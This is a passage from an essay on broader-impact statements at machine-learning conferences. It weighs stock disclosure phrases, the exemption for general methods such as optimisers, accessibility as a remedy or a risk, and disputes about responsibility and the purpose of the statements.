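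But the conferences wrote some of these phrases themselves. In 2020, NeurIPS supplied a sentence for work without foreseeable consequences, and some authors copied it without giving a reason. The instructions left in *Tool-Genesis* also warn authors that the ready-made sentence will be visible if the paper is later flagged for ethics review. Stock phrases are therefore a better argument for conferences to stop supplying the wording than to stop asking authors about harm.

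Many researchers also lack the training to predict social effects. Prunkl and colleagues compare the requirement to asking ethicists to write about whether a computer could feasibly implement their idea of fairness. They also describe an experiment in which a British funding body had nanoscience researchers list the possible environmental, health and societal impacts of their projects. Very few applicants addressed environmental impacts, and none addressed future effects on society. Most wrote about minor risks such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt "out of their depth".

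The same experiment suggests that bringing in specialists from other fields could help, because the applicants who considered larger impacts had done so. A path from a paper to a harm has a technical part and a social part, and authors need help mainly with the social part. Lee and colleagues, for example, only had to point out that networks would soon fit inside cheap cameras, not predict how a city would use the cameras.

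The last objection is about blame. Prunkl and colleagues worry that the requirement may suggest that individual researchers are best placed to judge the ethics of their own work, even though preventing harm takes many people. They add that researchers and their employers may fear legal or political trouble for naming a risk.

In *It's Time to Do Something* (2018), Hecht and colleagues called for peer review to consider harm, but they tried to separate disclosure from blame. Jessica Hullman (2020), in *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment*, quotes Hecht's advice that reviewers should evaluate authors on the "rigor with which they disclose their impacts" and not judge a paper for the impacts themselves. An author who frankly describes a serious harm would then do better than one who hides it.

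Hullman, a computer scientist, was not convinced that it would work that way at NeurIPS. The conference promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but it could reject one on ethical grounds, and the same reviewers handled both questions. A reviewer might notice a problem only because the author had described it well, and the statement would then have led to the rejection. An author with private knowledge of a risk might find it "slightly safer to keep it to myself".

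The numbers from that year make this fear seem exaggerated, though they don't dispel it. Of more than 9,000 submissions, only 13 papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics reviewers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven conditionally. Some of those seven had to discuss risks more clearly, so saying too little could also cause trouble. Nobody has reported how many of the 13 were flagged because of the authors' own statements.

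### The case for stating more

The NeurIPS exemption for optimisers is awkward because general-purpose methods may do more harm in total than specific ones. Suppose 100,000 teams adopt a better optimiser and one team in 1,000 is building something harmful. The optimiser then helps 100 harmful projects. If 50 people use a paper on swapping faces in videos, and half of them do so to deceive somebody, that paper helps 25. Yet NeurIPS asks for disclosure only in the face-swapping paper.

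Defenders of the exemption can accept this arithmetic. The face-swapping paper can warn about a specific harm, but every optimiser paper would have to include the same sentence, and telling readers that a method speeds up everything doesn't tell them what to guard against.

The argument for exempting general methods works well for most optimisers, but it fails when a general method makes a new use practical. Making training 10% faster changes little about what people can do, but shrinking a network until it fits in a doorbell may let thousands of people do something that previously required a data centre. Researchers who develop such a method can state specifically which devices can now run which networks, even though the method is general.

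Authors also know their method better and earlier than anyone else. Prunkl and colleagues argue that researchers are well placed to anticipate applications of their work and identify its technical limits and risks. They connect this to the "pacing problem", the long delay between a disruptive technology and the rules that govern it. If authors state a risk when they publish, regulators can start work earlier, perhaps by the few years that Kalluri and colleagues found between papers and patents.

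This argument has limits too. Authors who know a method well may not know its future users, and they have reasons to play down what they do know. Prunkl and colleagues note that companies may want their researchers to stress benefits or to stick to minor risks. The people who know most about a harm may therefore be the least free to write about it, and a conference can't remove that pressure by requiring a form.

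A simpler argument for stating more harms is that researchers should treat harms and benefits consistently. Hecht and colleagues observed that researchers routinely emphasise only the benefits of their work. An author who writes in the introduction that a method could help doctors has already predicted how other people will use it, and can hardly claim that harmful uses are too speculative to mention. Yang and colleagues are consistent, since they deny a direct path to benefits as well as to harms. Rudoler and colleagues are less so, since they list practical benefits, such as a more efficient way for practitioners to understand their training settings, but mention harms only to say that none is specific to their work.

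### Is accessibility a remedy or a risk?

The NeurIPS guidelines suggest "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML" as one way to reduce negative impacts, and ACL Rolling Review suggests the same for NLP. But some authors think accessibility contributes to harm. Hong and colleagues, who developed a tool for editing generated images, wrote in 2020 that easier content creation could help more kinds of people take part. They added that it "can lower the technical entry barrier to misusers", and gave deepfakes as an example.

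That warning was unusual. Of the 300 statements Nanayakkara and colleagues read, 17 described making technology available to more people, mostly as a benefit. For example, Ryabinin and Gusev hoped to let volunteers pool their computers to train models on a scale "currently available only to large corporations".

Whether wider access helps depends on the harm. Cheaper and more accessible models are a sensible remedy if the worry is that a few companies control a powerful technology, or that speakers of a small language have no translation system. But they usually make misuse worse, as the history of latent diffusion shows. The same list of remedies includes gated release, which makes a model less accessible, so an author worried about deepfakes could follow one suggestion and undo the other.

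NeurIPS probably first listed efficiency as a remedy for pollution. ACL Rolling Review still lists the environmental impact of training huge models as a risk. NeurIPS has dropped that example but still lists efficiency as a remedy, so an author who reads only its current guidelines could easily conclude that making any method more efficient reduces its harm.

### Facts, responsibility and purpose

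Some of these disagreements would end if researchers had better evidence, but others would continue even if everybody agreed on what will happen.

| Question | What the disagreement is about | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do smaller networks mostly protect privacy or mostly spread surveillance? | Facts | A study of which products use them |
| Does a small improvement make misuse more common? | Facts | A comparison of the cost and quality of misuse before and after |
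| Should authors state a harm that only somebody else could prevent? | Responsibility | A decision by the conference or the profession |
| Should authors answer for their field as well as their paper? | Responsibility | A decision by the conference or the profession |
| Is a vague or speculative statement better than none? | Purpose | A clear account of what the statement is for |

The factual questions are hard to answer because nobody can observe what would have happened without a particular paper. Researchers can still check predictions afterwards. For example, they could find out whether phone makers or surveillance camera makers adopted the methods discussed in the 2020 statements on smaller networks.

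Nanayakkara and colleagues discuss responsibility using the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between negligence and recklessness. Researchers are negligent if they fail to foresee and reduce an unreasonable risk, and reckless if they see such a risk and go ahead anyway. A good disclosure is a defence against negligence because it shows that the author has thought about the risk. But an author who describes a grave danger and then releases the code without any safeguard provides evidence of recklessness. This may be part of why authors prefer to name harms they can do something about, and why they favour the prevention test even though NeurIPS does not mention it.

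Researchers can also state a harm without accepting responsibility for it, just as a chemist who labels a bottle as poisonous does not take the blame for a poisoning. Blayney and colleagues do this when they warn readers about a danger but deny that their own paper adds much to it. Researchers who object to taking blame for other people's acts seem to think that disclosing a harm means admitting fault. The conferences could do more to correct this misunderstanding.

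The disagreement about purpose is the most basic, and the organisers contributed to it. Prunkl and colleagues found little explanation of what the 2020 statements were meant to achieve. Hullman looked through the official messages, attended related workshops and identified four possible aims. The statements might give authors practice in thinking about ethics, lead them to report their research in a more balanced way, help them find ideas for work on reducing harm, or give the organisers data on how researchers respond. Hullman could not tell whether the organisers valued reflection for its own sake or wanted to help others decide which technologies to pursue.

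How much authors should write about Adam depends on which of these aims matters most. If the aim is reflection, its inventors should spend time thinking about who will use it and what they will train, and it hardly matters whether the result is speculative or anyone reads it. If the aim is to inform regulators and other researchers, a sentence about people training deepfake models faster is useless because it applies equally to every other optimiser. The direct path instruction makes most sense as a rule for informing readers, but NeurIPS applies it through a self-assessment form, and some NeurIPS organisers wanted the form mainly to make authors think.
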